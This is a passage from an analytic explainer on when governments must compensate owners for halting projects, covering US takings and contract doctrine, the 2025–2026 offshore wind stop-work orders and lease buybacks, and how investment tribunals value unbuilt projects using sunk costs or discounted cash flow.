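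The Court made an exception for uses that the state's property or nuisance law already prohibited. Nuisance law lets neighbours stop an owner from using land in a way that seriously harms them. In the opinion's example, the government can order, without paying compensation, the removal of a nuclear power plant that turns out to stand on an earthquake fault, because the owner never had a right to endanger its neighbours that way. A legislature cannot invoke the exception simply by declaring a use harmful. When the case went back to the state courts, South Carolina failed to prove that the exception applied, and it ended up buying the lots.

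The *Lucas* rule applies only when a property loses very nearly all its value. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the owner claimed $3.15 million for wetlands he could not fill, but the rule did not apply because he could still build on a part worth $200,000.

### The three Penn Central factors

Most claims therefore come under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above the station. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the owner could still run the station at a reasonable profit and could transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

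The first factor is the economic impact. A court compares the value of the whole property with and without the regulation, so an owner cannot treat the forbidden part as a separate asset that has lost all its value. The Court of Federal Claims noted in *Brace v. United States* (2006) that it had generally found a taking only when the loss in value was well above 85 per cent.

A court also considers how far the regulation upset the reasonable expectations on which the owner invested. These resemble legitimate expectations in treaty law, but they are only one factor in the American test, and an owner can succeed without having received a specific promise.

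The last factor is the character of the government's action. A rule that applies to everyone and prevents harm weighs against compensation, while an order that singles out one owner, or resembles a seizure, weighs in favour. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) calls the meaning of this factor "often mysterious". The Supreme Court has never said how much weight each factor carries, so lawyers find it hard to predict who will win.

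### A hydrogen store under all three tests

Suppose a company pays $30 million for land above a salt dome in Louisiana, then spends another $270 million hollowing out caverns and installing compressors to store hydrogen. Five years later, another company's hydrogen storage site explodes in Texas, and Congress permanently bans underground hydrogen storage. An oil company would still pay $30 million for the Louisiana site.

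The government has not physically taken anything. If it had ordered the company to let the navy store fuel in the caverns, it would have had to pay compensation.

The company also can't rely on *Lucas*, because the site is still worth $30 million. If Congress had banned every use of the site, the government would have to show that Louisiana law already allowed neighbours to stop the hydrogen storage. Records of gas leaking from this site would help the government much more than evidence of an explosion in another state.

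The company has lost 90 per cent of its $300 million, which strongly supports a claim under *Penn Central*. It built lawfully, but in a dangerous industry where it could expect stricter rules. The ban applies to every store and aims to prevent explosions. The company would probably lose on these facts. Its chances would improve if Congress had closed only this store, or if the record showed that the ban's real purpose was to protect a competing industry.

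### Paying for a temporary taking

In 1978 a flood destroyed a church's campground in a canyon near Los Angeles. The county then banned all construction there under an interim ordinance, and the church sued for compensation. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that if a regulation takes all use of a property, the government must pay for the time it was in force, even if it later repeals the regulation. Before this ruling, California could withdraw a rule after a court found it to be a taking and owe nothing for the time it had been in force.

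The Court had assumed that the ordinance took all use of the land, without deciding whether it did. A California court later decided that it had not, because the county was protecting lives and the ban was a reasonable interim measure. The church therefore received no payment, even though its case had established the right to it.

*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned two moratoria that stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while the agency prepared a plan. The landowners argued that *Lucas* applied because they had lost all use of their land for that period. The Court rejected this because property includes the right to future use, and land keeps most of its value during a building ban if building will later resume. It also feared that automatic payment would push planners into hasty decisions. The owners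 might have had a claim under *Penn Central*, but they did not pursue one on appeal.

Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, courts normally use the *Penn Central* factors to decide whether a moratorium is a taking. If it is, *First English* requires the government to pay compensation for the whole period, even if it has since lifted the moratorium.

As a result, a permanent ban repealed after two years can count as a total loss, but a moratorium set at two years from the start cannot, even though the owner loses the same two years. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that a government could avoid *Lucas* by labelling its ban temporary. The distinction still makes some economic sense, because an owner under a moratorium can sell or borrow against the prospect of resuming, while a permanent ban destroys that prospect. It makes less sense when officials keep extending a short halt, since buyers will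 stop believing in the end date.

### When a delay becomes too long

There is no fixed length at which a moratorium becomes a taking. The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of moratoria longer than a year, but it accepted 32 months because the trial court had found that the agency acted in good faith and needed the time. Owners around the lake also tended to wait about 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, so the delay harmed most of them little. A power plant developer with loans to repay could show much greater harm.

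The Federal Circuit treats a delay in deciding on a permit as a taking only if the delay is "extraordinary." In *Wyatt v. United States* (2001), a coal mining case, the court said it would rarely find such a delay unless officials had acted in bad faith. In *Bass Enterprises v. United States* (2004), it found no taking when the government held up drilling on federal oil and gas leases for 45 months to study the risk to a neighboring nuclear waste site.

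The way courts measure the loss makes temporary claims even harder to win. *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011) concerned a law that kept the owner of an apartment building in a low-rent housing programme for five more years. The owner lost most of its potential income during those years, but the Federal Circuit compared the loss with the building's value over its whole life. The loss was 18 per cent of that value, far too little for the claim to succeed. A claim over a two-year halt to a power station with 30 years left to run would usually fail for the same reason.

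An owner's best evidence is therefore proof that the halt caused permanent damage, for example because a lender withdrew or an essential contract lapsed. The owner should also ask the agency repeatedly, in writing, what it still needs before it can decide. If the agency cannot say, the owner has some evidence that the delay serves no purpose.

### Closing a whole line of business

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas when brewing was legal. The state then banned alcohol, and the brewery's value fell from $10,000 to $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that banning a use of property that the legislature considers harmful to health, morals or safety is not a taking. The Court reached the same result in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) for a Los Angeles brickyard whose owner said the land had lost more than 90 per cent of its value.

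*Lucas* later limited these cases without overruling them. The harmfulness of a banned use no longer excuses a state from paying when land loses all its value, but Mugler's and Hadacheck's properties had each kept some value. The owner of a closed power station is in much the same position if the industrial land under it is still valuable.

*United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) is the closest case to a nationwide order to stop an industry. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to mines producing copper and other metals needed for the war. The order lasted until mid-1945. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines and because the war justified severe restrictions.

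The government had to compensate Pewee Coal because it had run the company's mine, but it owed the gold companies nothing for ordering theirs to close. Justice Harlan dissented in *Central Eureka* because he thought the order had the same practical effect as taking possession. He was right about the effect on the owners, since an idle mine earns them nothing whoever controls it. But the majority's rule still stands, and it gives a government a good defence when it closes a whole industry in an emergency. The defence would be weaker for a permanent closure in peacetime, because the gold companies could reopen their mines once the order ended, with the ore still in the ground.

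The government can sometimes even destroy property without paying. As Japanese forces approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals there. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the companies had to bear the loss.

### Why equipment gets less protection than land

In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court remarked that owners of personal property (things other than land and buildings) should know that new regulation might make it worthless, because the state has traditionally had strong control over commerce. Lower courts have applied this idea to bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun.

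In December 2018 the federal firearms agency announced that bump stocks counted as machine guns, which federal law had banned, if new, since 1986. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without compensation. A group of owners and dealers who had destroyed tens of thousands sued in *Modern Sportsman v. United States*. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their claim in 2019 because the government had used its power to protect the public and had not taken the devices for its own use. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit rejected a similar claim on a narrower ground. It held that, because of the existing ban, owners had never had a right to possess bump stocks that the rule could take.

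The Supreme Court then held in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that bump stocks are not machine guns. That undermines *McCutchen*, but not *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), in which another appeals court held that Maryland's own ban was not a taking. Owners did not have to give their devices to the government, and the court would not extend the *Lucas* rule to personal property.

The Supreme Court has not settled that last point. Musser describes a Massachusetts case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which two judges agreed that the state could not make tobacco companies disclose their ingredients without paying. One thought the total-loss rule covered trade secrets, which the Supreme Court treats as property, while the other would have limited it to land. In *TakeTok*, a law student's comment on the law requiring TikTok's sale or ban, Marien (2025) finds that lower courts contradict one another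 on how *Penn Central* applies to intangible assets and national security. He would resolve this by asking whether owners could reasonably expect such a ban, given the long history of uncompensated bans on contraband.

The owner of the hydrogen store should therefore claim for the site as a working plant, including the compressors. If it claims for the compressors alone, the government will answer that anyone who buys machinery takes the risk that the law will forbid its use.

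### Contract claims

A company with a contract avoids most of these problems. It does not have to prove a total loss or argue about expectations, because the government must pay for breaking its promise. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count goodwill, an accounting item, towards their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and several of the banks collapsed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable. Congress could change the rules, but the government had promised to bear the cost to these banks if it did.

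The closest energy cases involve offshore oil leases. Mobil and Marathon paid about $156 million in 1981 for leases off North Carolina. In 1990 Congress barred the Interior Department from approving drilling there until it had studied the risks further. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ordered the government to return the $156 million because it had sold the leases on the terms of the earlier law. The companies did not have to prove that they would otherwise have received permission to drill. In *Eco Oro*, by contrast, the company won on liability but got nothing because it could not prove that it would have obtained its licence.

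*Amber Resources v. United States* (2008) followed *Mobil Oil*. A change in the law had given California a say over whether companies could keep undeveloped oil leases off its coast, and the Federal Circuit upheld an order for the government to return about $1.1 billion. In both cases the government returned what it had received for the leases but paid nothing for the oil the companies never produced.

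An important defence for the government is the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it is not liable for breach of contract if a public and general law happens to prevent it from performing. A nationwide ban on an activity that did not single out government contracts would give the government a better argument than it had in *Mobil Oil*, where the law applied to one stretch of coast and blocked leases the government had sold. A company that leases land or buys rights from the government should ask for a clause requiring repayment if a later law stops the project.

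### The wind farms that went to court

The Trump administration's orders against offshore wind show how developers choose between these remedies. In April 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on Empire Wind 1, off New York. It lifted the order a month later, reportedly after talks with the state about gas pipelines (Congressional Research Service, *Trump Administration Actions to Curtail Offshore Wind Energy Development Meet Judicial Resistance*, 2026). In August it stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, and a court blocked that order a month later. On 22 December the department suspended five wind farms for 90 days, saying that turbines interfered with military radar.

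The developers of all five asked for injunctions, and all had won them by 2 February 2026. They argued that the orders were arbitrary, not that the government had taken their property. The judges read the classified report behind the orders. Judge Royce Lamberth noted that officials had waited a month before acting on it and had publicly complained about wind power's cost and effect on wildlife, according to the National Law Review's *Court Lifts Stop-Work Orders for Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* (2026).

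Compensation would have been a poor substitute for resuming work. Equinor had already invested more than $4 billion in Empire Wind (Rigzone's *Orsted, Equinor File Legal Challenges to Wind Farm Halt* (2026)) and could not easily replace the specialised ships it had booked. When Lamberth lifted the halt on Sunrise Wind, the last of the five projects, he agreed with the other judges that losing such vessels was irreparable harm (JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026)). A takings claim over a 90-day halt would also have been weak under *Tahoe-Sierra*, unless the government had kept extending the halt.

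The injunctions let work resume but provided no compensation for the lost weeks. In December 2025, a court struck down the administration's freeze on all new wind permits in a separate case brought by states. The government dropped its appeal in June 2026, as Farah and Clark (2026) report in *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*.

### The leases that the government refunded

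After it failed in court to stop the projects under construction, the administration began paying other developers to give up leases they had not yet built on. TotalEnergies made the first deal in March 2026. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration's latest buyback of offshore wind leases* puts the total at about $3.9 billion after RWE's settlement in August.

| Project or leaseholder | Stage | What the developer sought | What it obtained |
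|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | About 87% built | Two injunctions | Both granted |
| Empire Wind 1 | About 60% built | An injunction against the second order | First order lifted, second blocked |
| Sunrise Wind | Nearly half built | An injunction | Granted |
| Coastal Virginia | Under construction | An injunction | Granted |
| Vineyard Wind 1 | Under construction | An injunction | Granted |
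| TotalEnergies, two leases | Not built | A refund | $928 million |
| Bluepoint and Golden State, two leases | Not built | A refund | Nearly $900 million agreed |
| Invenergy, four leases | Not built | A refund | $765 million agreed |
| RWE, three leases | Not built | A refund | $1.22 billion agreed |

These refunds resemble the result in *Mobil Oil*, but the companies had not sued. The State of New York's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which six other states joined, describes the terms for TotalEnergies' New York lease. The settlement states that the government would have suspended the project indefinitely for security reasons, and that the company would then have sued for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims. To get back the $795 million it had paid, TotalEnergies first had to spend the same amount on oil and gas, though spending since November 2025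 counted.

The states argue that this was not a genuine dispute. The money came from the Judgment Fund, a permanent federal fund for court judgments and for settlements of actual or imminent litigation. The complaint quotes TotalEnergies' chief executive saying that the company took the initiative. The states also point out that offshore leasing law already sets the compensation for a cancelled lease at either the lease's fair value or the company's spending on it plus interest and minus its revenue, whichever is lower. If the lease had lost value since the auction, a full refund could exceed that amount.

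TotalEnergies would have had a respectable contract claim if the government had suspended the project. A January 2025 amendment to its lease required officials to find a specific harm before suspending or cancelling it over a threat of serious harm. But the government had issued no suspension order when the two sides settled, so the states have the better argument about the fund. Tony Irish, a former Interior Department lawyer, said that an agency rarely settles without active proceedings, though the fund can also cover an imminent threat of litigation (Office of Rep. Huffman's *Trump's $1B deal sinking offshore wind draws legal scrutiny*).

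Even though the US government was willing to settle, it did not pay RWE for lost profits. RWE's leases had cost about $1.26 billion, according to MarineLink's *RWE, Trump Reach $1.22b agreement to Cancel Offshore Wind Leases*, so the $1.22 billion settlement was slightly less than the purchase price. RWE still did far better than Shell, which lost $2.1 billion when it gave up its oil and gas leases off Alaska in 2016, according to Canary Media's *Trump's $1B offshore wind payout to TotalEnergies sparks legal concerns*.

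The developers may not be able to rely on the deals. In September 2026, eight states challenged another $1.4 billion of refunds and asked the courts to restore the leases (PhillyVoice, *N.J. joins lawsuit challenging Trump's payouts to stop offshore wind projects*, 2026). California has sued separately. If the states win, a company might have to return its refund and take back a lease that the government will not let it use.

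### Reopening the approval of a finished wind farm

The administration has since tried another approach, asking courts to send wind farm approvals back to the Interior Department for reconsideration. In August 2026 a judge agreed to this for Atlantic Shores, a stalled project off New Jersey. The government has made the same request for Revolution Wind, which has finished construction, according to Gulf News' *Trump again targets offshore wind*.

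If the department withdrew that approval and the turbines had to stop permanently, the owners would have a much stronger takings claim than any developer had over the 90-day suspensions. They built the wind farm in reliance on a federal approval, and a lease for wind power has little value if the turbines cannot run. They could also sue for breach of the lease, as Mobil did. The government would probably answer that the original approval was unlawful and never gave them a right to operate. The owners should therefore defend the approval in the present case, because losing there would weaken both claims for money.

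## Calculating compensation: money spent or profits lost

When the US government bought back offshore wind leases, it refunded roughly what the developers had paid but did not compensate them for the electricity they had hoped to sell. Owners who go to arbitration usually ask for that lost income too. If the project never opened, the tribunal must decide whether the owner lost only the money it had spent or also the profits it expected. Awards for unbuilt projects have ranged from nothing to several billion dollars.

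### The rule from the Chorzów factory

In 1922 Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia. A convention between Germany and Poland barred Poland from taking such property, even if it paid, except under narrow conditions. In *Case Concerning The Factory At Chorzów* (1928), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must "wipe-out all the consequences of the illegal act" as far as possible. Since Poland could not return the factory, it owed the factory's value at the time of payment, plus any further loss the seizure had caused.

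If Poland had been entitled to expropriate the factory and had merely failed to pay, it would have owed the factory's value at the time of the taking, plus interest. The Court wanted a different sum for an unlawful taking, which would otherwise cost a state no more than a lawful one.

The Court never calculated an amount under its rule. It had ordered experts to value the factory, but Germany and Poland settled, and the Court's president ended the enquiry (PCIJ, 1929).

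Tribunals still start from this rule. They calculate the loss by subtracting what the investment is worth now from what it would have been worth without the state's act. According to the *Draft guidelines on the calculation of damages and compensation* (2025), prepared by the secretariat of the United Nations trade law commission (UNCITRAL), an expropriated investment is usually worth nothing to its owner afterwards, so lawful and unlawful takings often lead to the same award, the full market value. Market value is the price a willing and informed buyer would pay a willing and informed seller, with neither under pressure to deal.

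When unfair treatment leaves an owner with part of its investment, the loss must be calculated differently from the loss in an expropriation. In *Pey Casado v. Chile*, a committee annulled the damages because the tribunal had found unfair treatment but calculated the loss as it would for an expropriation. A second tribunal then held that the claimants had not shown what the unfair treatment itself had cost them. An owner who claims for both unfair treatment and expropriation should give the tribunal a separate figure for each.

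### Two ways to value the loss

Under the sunk-cost method, compensation equals what the owner has spent on the project and cannot recover. The owner must prove that it spent the money itself, on this investment, and that the amounts were not clearly unreasonable. Tribunals tend to use this method when the project has never produced anything, when a forecast of its income would be a guess, or when the owner claims far more than it invested.

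The discounted cash flow (DCF) method values the project by the income it would have earned. A euro due in ten years is worth less than a euro today, because the owner has to wait for it and may never receive it. The formula reduces each year's income accordingly and adds up the results:

Value = CF₀ + CF₁ ÷ (1 + r) + CF₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + CFₙ ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

- CF₀ is the project's net cash on the valuation date, which is negative if the owner still has to spend money at that point.
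- CF₁, CF₂ and so on are the net cash in each later year, meaning income minus running costs and further investment.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return that an investor would demand for waiting and for taking the risk.
- n is the last year in which the project would have earned or cost anything.

UNCITRAL suggests that tribunals use discounted cash flow (DCF) only if the business has a record of past earnings, an established market, and future income that can be forecast reliably. It adds that the discount rate must be workable and that the business should operate in a regulated market. An unbuilt project has no earnings record, so a tribunal that applied these criteria strictly would never use DCF for one.

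Tribunals can also look at what buyers have paid for similar projects or offered for the halted one. They mostly use these prices to check the result of another method, because few projects are closely alike and the ones that sell well are often the ones that succeeded.

### One tidal power station, six figures

A hypothetical company has spent €200 million on a tidal power station and must spend another €300 million now to finish it. The station would bring in €100 million a year after running costs for 20 years, with the first payment at the end of year 4. The government bans tidal power before the company spends the €300 million.

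The sunk-cost method gives €200 million, assuming the company cannot sell or reuse anything.

DCF leaves out that €200 million, because the company has already spent it whether or not the station opens. CF₀ is minus €300 million, and the cash flow is then zero for three years and €100 million a year in years 4 to 23. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the first of these payments is worth about €68 million today and the last about €11 million. All 20 together are worth about €640 million today, and subtracting the €300 million still to be spent leaves €340 million. At 15 per cent, the same income is worth €412 million, which leaves €112 million.

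If the station still needed a final permit and had a 50 per cent chance of getting it, each DCF figure would halve. This assumes the company would have waited for the permit before spending the €300 million.

| Method | Approval certain (€ million) | 50% chance of approval (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 200 | 200 |
| DCF at 10% | 340 | 170 |
| DCF at 15% | 112 | 56 |

The company would receive more from a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation in the case worth €340 million, and more from claiming its costs in the other three. The two methods give the same amount at a discount rate of about 12.7 per cent if approval is certain, or at a rate of 10 per cent if the chance of approval is about 59 per cent.

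So a government should check what a project was worth before insisting on compensation based on sunk costs, which is not always the cheaper method. Otherwise, it could pay €200 million for a project that a buyer would have valued at €56 million.

Small changes in the forecast also have large effects. The €340 million would fall by about €58 million if the first payment came a year later, and by €64 million if the yearly income were 10 per cent lower. UNCITRAL notes that the two sides' experts often disagree because their lawyers gave them different assumptions, and recommends that the experts show how each assumption changes the result.

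Tribunals also disagree about whether the discount rate should include the risk that the state will expropriate. In *Gold Reserve v. Venezuela*, the tribunal left this risk out so that the state would not benefit from its own wrongdoing. The tribunal in *Saint-Gobain v. Venezuela* thought a real buyer would have taken it into account. If fear of expropriation alone raised the rate from 10 to 15 per cent, including it would save the tidal station's government €228 million. It makes sense to leave out the risk of conduct the treaty forbids but include the risk of lawful regulation, because the treaty never protected the owner against that. In practice, experts struggle to separate the two risks.

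### What tribunals awarded for unbuilt projects

Bear Creek claimed about 522 million US dollars after Peru unlawfully stopped its Santa Ana silver mine. In 2017 the tribunal awarded it about 18 million, or 3.5 per cent of the claim, to cover what it had spent. The mine still lacked many of the permits it needed and the company had little evidence of local support, so the tribunal found its profits too uncertain to value by discounted cash flow (DCF). Philippe Sands, an arbitrator in the case who later dissented in *Eco Oro*, would have halved the award because he thought the company had contributed to the unrest.

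Tethyan Copper had not built its mine either, but it won far more. Pakistan refused it a mining lease in 2011 for the Reko Diq copper and gold deposit. In 2019 an ICSID tribunal awarded it about 6 billion dollars, of which 4 billion was for lost profits, according to Mehranvar. Most of the rest was interest. The tribunal valued the mine as if the company had received the lease. It was willing to forecast the mine's income because the company had completed a detailed feasibility study and copper and gold sell at world prices.

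Mehranvar, who wants to abolish these arbitrations, calls the profits speculative. The criticism is partly fair, because the study was the company's own plan and nobody had tested it by running the mine. But Tethyan had a surveyed deposit and a product with a public price, which tribunals may see as a partial substitute for an earnings record. Very large awards are also rare. Mehranvar counts 18 known awards above $1 billion among more than 1,460 known cases.

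The Rockhopper tribunal also used DCF, for an oil field that had never produced. It awarded €184 million before tax, plus about €6.7 million for decommissioning costs, according to arbitration.org's AI-generated case summary, *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc*. The tribunal valued the field as of 29 January 2016, the day Italy refused the concession. Rockhopper had bought the companies that held the project for about €36 million 17 months before that date, and oil prices had fallen by more than half in between.

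The finding on liability explains part of the gap. A buyer in 2014 was paying for an application that might fail, whereas the tribunal had decided that Rockhopper already had a right to the concession, so it did not need to reduce the value for the risk of refusal. If that were the only difference, the purchase price would imply that the buyer and seller saw about a one-in-five chance of success. The comparison is rough, but it shows how much compensation can depend on whether the owner proves a right to the final permit. Before the new tribunal, Italy can cite the purchase price as evidence of the field's value, and Rockhopper will have to explain why the field was worth five times as much so soon afterwards.

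These awards don't follow a consistent rule. Bear Creek and Tethyan both lacked permits, yet Bear Creek received its costs and Tethyan received decades of profits. The quality of the technical evidence and the product's market seem to have mattered, but so did the arbitrators' willingness to rely on a forecast.

### Germany's price per unit of electricity

The German nuclear settlement paid owners a fixed price for each unused megawatt-hour, which resembles a payment for lost income, but only for a limited quantity. It also paid them for devalued investments, which was closer to repaying sunk costs, but only for money they had spent in reliance on the 2010 extension. It did not apply either method to the reactors as a whole.

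With this approach, the two sides do not have to forecast the plant's total income over its remaining life. They still have to agree on a price, which should reflect when the owner would have sold the electricity and what it would have cost to produce. The method works best where a statute or contract fixes how much the owner may produce. The tidal company could not use it if its licence set only a 20-year operating period, because the parties would then have to estimate its output.

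### Choosing the valuation date

For a lawful expropriation, treaties usually set the valuation date just before the taking or before the public knew of it, so that the threat of expropriation doesn't lower the compensation. Under the *Chorzów* rule, the owner can ask for a later date if the taking was unlawful and the property has since gained value.

If electricity prices rose after the ban, so that the tidal station could have earned €150 million a year, recalculating at 10 per cent would give about €660 million instead of €340 million. UNCITRAL reports that only a few tribunals have awarded such increases, one of them in *ADC v. Hungary*, a case about Budapest airport. A government that halts a project in an industry with volatile prices should still include this possibility in its estimate.

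Allowing the later date favours owners, because they can ask for it when prices have risen and keep the earlier date when prices have fallen. But the *Chorzów* court had a good reason to allow it, since the owner would still have had the property when its value rose if the state had obeyed the law.

### How interest and tax change the award

A claim can take ten years from the halt to payment, and interest compensates the owner for waiting. With simple interest, the state pays interest only on the original sum. With compound interest, which tribunals increasingly use, it also pays interest on the interest. On the tidal company's sunk costs of €200 million, ten years would have these effects:

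| Interest | Total after ten years (€ million) |
|---|---|
| 2% compound | 244 |
| 5% simple | 300 |
| 5% compound | 326 |
| 8% compound | 432 |

Most treaties mention interest only for lawful expropriation, so tribunals choose the rate themselves. They may consider the investor's or the state's borrowing costs, interbank rates, or the return on safe government debt. UNCITRAL lists *Bear Creek* among the cases that considered the state's borrowing costs. Using the state's borrowing rate treats the owner as a forced lender to the state, but it makes a poor country with expensive debt pay more than a rich one for the same wrong.

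In *Rockhopper*, the interest rate was Euribor (a rate at which banks lend to each other) plus 4 per cent, compounded each year. Even at a flat 4 per cent, interest from the refusal to the award would have added about €54 million to the €184 million. In *Santa Elena*, the Costa Rican nature reserve case, the land was worth $4.15 million when the state took it in 1978. The tribunal awarded $16 million in 2000, mostly because of compound interest. A state that expects to lose can therefore save money by paying the undisputed part of a claim early. Some tribunals give the state a few months after the award to pay before further interest begins.

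Tax can alter the sum as much as interest does. If tax would have taken a quarter of the tidal station's yearly income, the value at 10 per cent would fall from €340 million to about €180 million. An owner who received €340 million tax-free would be better off than if the station had opened. If the tribunal awards the after-tax value and a government then taxes the award, the owner pays tax twice on the same income. Both sides should ask the tribunal to state which value it is awarding and who must pay any tax on it. The German contract settled this point in advance.

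### Losses the owner could have avoided

An owner must take reasonable steps to reduce its loss, a duty known as mitigation. It may have to sell equipment, renegotiate contracts or stop paying for work that is no longer needed. If the tidal company spends €2 million removing its turbines and sells them for €30 million, its sunk-cost claim falls from €200 million to €172 million. If it doesn't sell them, the state can ask the tribunal to deduct what a sale would have brought in.

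A state that argues the owner failed to mitigate its losses has to prove that the owner acted unreasonably. In *SPP v. Egypt*, the tribunal held that the investor did not have to accept an unsuitable alternative. In *AIG v. Kazakhstan*, the tribunal warned that forcing an investor to accept a solution that favoured the state would let states break their obligations with impunity. A government that wants to rely on mitigation should therefore make a realistic written offer, such as a replacement site with its permits already in place.

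A tribunal can also reduce damages if the owner's carelessness contributed materially to the loss. In *MTD v. Chile*, the investor bore half the loss because it had bought land for a new town without properly checking whether the planning rules allowed one.

The owner must not receive the same money twice either. The tidal company cannot add its €200 million of spending to the €340 million, because it would have had to recover that spending from the station's income. If a national court compensates the company and its foreign parent then wins an arbitration over the same ban, the tribunal should deduct what the company has received. Shareholders may be able to sue separately from the company, so a state that settles with one of them should make sure the others also give up their claims.

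### Whether an unbuilt project is worth more than its costs

UNCITRAL's *Summary of the ninth intersessional meeting on investor-State dispute settlement (ISDS) reform* (2026) describes a debate among experts in Santiago in November 2025 over whether tribunals should stop using discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation for projects with no record of profit. One expert wanted an outright ban. Supporters of a limit could cite World Bank guidelines from 1992 and the International Law Commission's articles of 2001, which both urge caution about lost profits without such a record. A business plan is weak evidence of profits if the project has never had a customer, and the claimant may have written the plan. Reimbursing costs returns what the investor put in without making the public pay for profits that might never have existed.

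The usual reply is that buyers pay for a project's expected profits. If the tidal company had its permit, it might have sold the project for €340 million the day before the ban. The buyer's sunk costs would then have been €340 million, so the award for the same station would have been much larger only because it had been sold.

Mining and oil companies also object that repaying only the money spent on a halted project leaves out the cost of failed exploration. A company may spend €20 million on each of ten sites and find something at only one. If the state can halt that one and repay €20 million, the company loses the €180 million it spent on the other nine, which it had expected the successful site to cover. Under a strict sunk-cost rule, the more valuable a discovery is, the smaller the share of its worth the state would have to pay to halt it.

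These replies show that costs are a poor measure of value, but they don't make forecasts reliable. A price that somebody paid or offered shortly before the halt is better evidence than either, because the buyer was risking its own money. In *Khan Resources v. Mongolia*, the tribunal relied on a purchase offer and adjusted it for the effect of the state's wrongful conduct. UNCITRAL also cites *Windstream*, the Ontario wind case, as an example of a tribunal relying on comparable transactions. Where no such price exists and the final permit was uncertain, sunk costs are the safer choice, provided the state is still allowed to show that the project was worth less than the owner had spent, since investment treaties don't insure investors against bad projects.

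### Proposals for reform

Governments negotiate changes to investor-state arbitration in UNCITRAL's Working Group III. UNCITRAL's *Remaining provisions on procedural and cross-cutting issues* (2026) sets out the group's draft rule on damages, draft provision 20. Damages would have to reflect loss that the breach directly caused, rest on satisfactory evidence and not be "inherently speculative". Tribunals could not award damages to punish the state, and interest would run at a risk-free rate. If that rate were 2 per cent, the tidal company would receive €82 million less after ten years than at 5 per cent compound.

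Two more sentences are in square brackets because governments have not agreed on them. The first would let a tribunal award expected future income only after examining the facts of the case, including whether the investment had operated long enough to show it was profitable. The second would cap damages at what the claimant had spent on the investment, adjusted for inflation.

The cap goes much further than the argument about unbuilt projects, because it would also apply to a plant that cost €200 million 20 years ago and whose earnings now make it worth €1 billion. The cap could conflict with treaties that promise market value for expropriated property, unless the states also changed those treaties. Some of the experts in Santiago proposed a compromise that would cap compensation at the amount invested plus a reasonable return. If the tidal company had spent its €200 million three years before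 the ban, a return of 6 per cent a year would raise its cap to about €238 million. A cap is only a maximum, so a company whose project was worth €56 million should still receive €56 million. Others at the meeting warned against turning sunk costs into a minimum payment for failed investments.

UNCITRAL's draft guidelines would let tribunals choose the method but have them ask the parties to justify any use of DCF. They also suggest that experts could withhold their final figures at first, so that arbitrators judge the reasoning before a large number influences them. Another proposal would make investors who exaggerate their claims pay more of the legal costs. That may deter small claimants more than large ones, since investors spend an average of 6.4 million dollars on a case, which is little compared with a claim for 500 million.

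Progress has been slow. The working group last considered the damages provision in a formal session in September 2024, according to UNCITRAL (2026). In January 2026 it gave priority to procedural rules that it could finish by July. CCSI's *Time, Form and Coalitions*, from the Columbia research centre where Mehranvar works, warned that the postponed debate on damages might never take place, though its authors disclosed that they favour reform. IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* also reports the deferral. UNCITRAL adopted documents on other parts of the reform at its session in June and July, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026). Delegates discussed the wider reform again in Viet Nam in September, according to IOMed (2026), an international mediation body that attended as an observer.

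India's 2024 treaties with the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan were cited in Santiago as examples of agreements that already exclude future profits or limit damages to the loss actually suffered. Most older treaties contain no such limit, so an owner claiming under one should prepare both a sunk-cost figure and a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation, and the state should be ready to answer both.

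## Designing a halt to limit what it costs

A company that runs a licensed plant can claim far more compensation than one that has not yet applied for a permit. A government planning a halt can therefore reduce its costs by choosing what to stop and when. The cheaper options usually let existing projects run longer.

### Refusing new permits but keeping old ones

In April 2018 New Zealand's government announced that it would grant no new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration, and parliament passed the ban that November. Companies that already held permits kept them and the chance to produce any oil or gas they found. A claimant would have had to argue that it had a right to permits the government had not yet issued, and no treaty claim over the ban is publicly known.

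The government avoided compensation by leaving existing production alone. Some exploration permits ran until about 2030, and a discovery under one of them could have led to decades of drilling. The ban was also easy to undo, and a new government had parliament repeal it in July 2025. If a government instead pays an owner to dismantle a power station, the next government is unlikely to reverse the closure. If companies take up new permits under the repeal, a later government that wants to restore the ban will have to honour those permits or pay compensation for them.

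### Setting a distant end date

In December 2020 Denmark cancelled its next round of North Sea licences and all later ones, and set 2050 as the end date for oil and gas production. Most Danish production comes under a concession that expires in 2042, so the end date took little from the concession's holders.

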